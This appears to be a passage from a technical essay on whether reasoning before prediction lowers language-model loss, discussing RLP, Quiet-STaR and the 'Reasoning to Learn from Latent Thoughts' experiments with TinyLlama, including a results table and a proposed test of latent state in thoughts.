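A fall of 0.27 nats is surprisingly large. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives an excess loss of about 0.32 nats per token for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used for Qwen3. The fit is based on different text and tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that RLP would have removed most of the excess loss on Wikipedia. In Quiet-STaR, the average loss hardly changed.

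We can't tell from these figures how much loss reasoning removes, because they compare the trained model with the original, not with one given additional ordinary training. We also don't know whether the model wrote thoughts when it was scored. If it did, the fall in loss combines the effects of the thoughts and the training. Otherwise, the figures show only that RLP improved the model's ordinary predictions, not how much thinking before predicting helps. Models also commonly train on Wikipedia, so a thought might help this one recall an article it has already seen.

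### Learning from thoughts about the text

Reasoning can also help a model learn from text, even if the model doesn't later reason before predicting each token. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a document as the condensed result of reasoning that its author did not write down. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read mathematical web pages and supply the missing background and steps for every few sentences. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages with these thoughts inserted. Every method in the table used up to 8 billion training tokens.

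| Training text | MATH (harder problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion different tokens of web pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with inferred thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The rewritten pages are the most useful control because they also contain reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. The inserted thoughts did even better, which suggests that placing the reasoning just before the text it explains helps.

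These thoughts don't measure how much loss reasoning could remove before a prediction, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them with the following text in view. A thought could simply reveal the next sentence, and the loss on that sentence would then be close to zero. To avoid this, Ruan and colleagues use a bound on the probability of the text that also counts the cost of the thought:

log P(text) ≥ average of [log P(thought and text) − log Q(thought | text)].

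P is the probability the model gives without seeing the text in advance, and Q is the probability that it writes the thought after reading the text. A thought that reveals the next sentence makes it easy to predict, but the thought itself is about as hard to predict as the sentence was without it.

In another experiment, TinyLlama generated its own thoughts after brief training on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. In each round, it generated four candidates for every piece of text, selection favored those that scored well on the bound, and a new copy of the model trained on the results. Scores on MATH improved for three rounds and the bound improved for four, which shows that the gains don't depend entirely on a stronger model. However, further training on mathematical pages tended to raise the loss on general web text, so a model could get better at mathematical reasoning and worse at predicting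 ordinary text.

### Single passes and stored facts

When writing a thought lowers the loss on a token, the model had excess loss there, but it might not have been able to remove that loss in a single pass. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps, which is why running a layer repeatedly helped so much with addition. If a scaling law's fitted floor includes loss that no single pass could remove, a model that writes thoughts could get below that floor.

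Researchers could test whether a model needs the extra steps of explicit reasoning by training it to predict without them. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a method that gradually moves a model to harder forms of reasoning, then returns it to ordinary next-token prediction. If the model kept its gain on difficult tokens, that would show that a single pass is enough and that ordinary pretraining had failed to find the solution. If it lost the gain, it might need the extra steps, or the training might have failed to transfer a skill that fits in one pass.

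The published examples of thoughts also contain little sign of a world model. Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts helped most where recalling information, such as the name of a theorem, or beginning the next step of a proof was useful. In one example, a thought restating the reaction that produces magnesium nitride helped predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. Other useful thoughts were rough drafts of the next few words. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the thought mentions that the next token might be a backslash used in typesetting mathematics. An RLP thought about a school ornament competition predicts that the article will next describe what the winning classes receive, which requires knowing how such articles usually continue.

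However, a thought can contain latent state, and researchers could check whether the model uses it. After "She put four coins in the jar, took one out and added two", a useful thought would give the running count and end at five. If the model relies on that count, changing the last number in the thought to six should make it predict six. Thoughts of the same length that only repeat the original numbers would control for recall and extra computation. To run the same test on ordinary stories, people would have to find the tokens that depend on such a count and write the altered thoughts.
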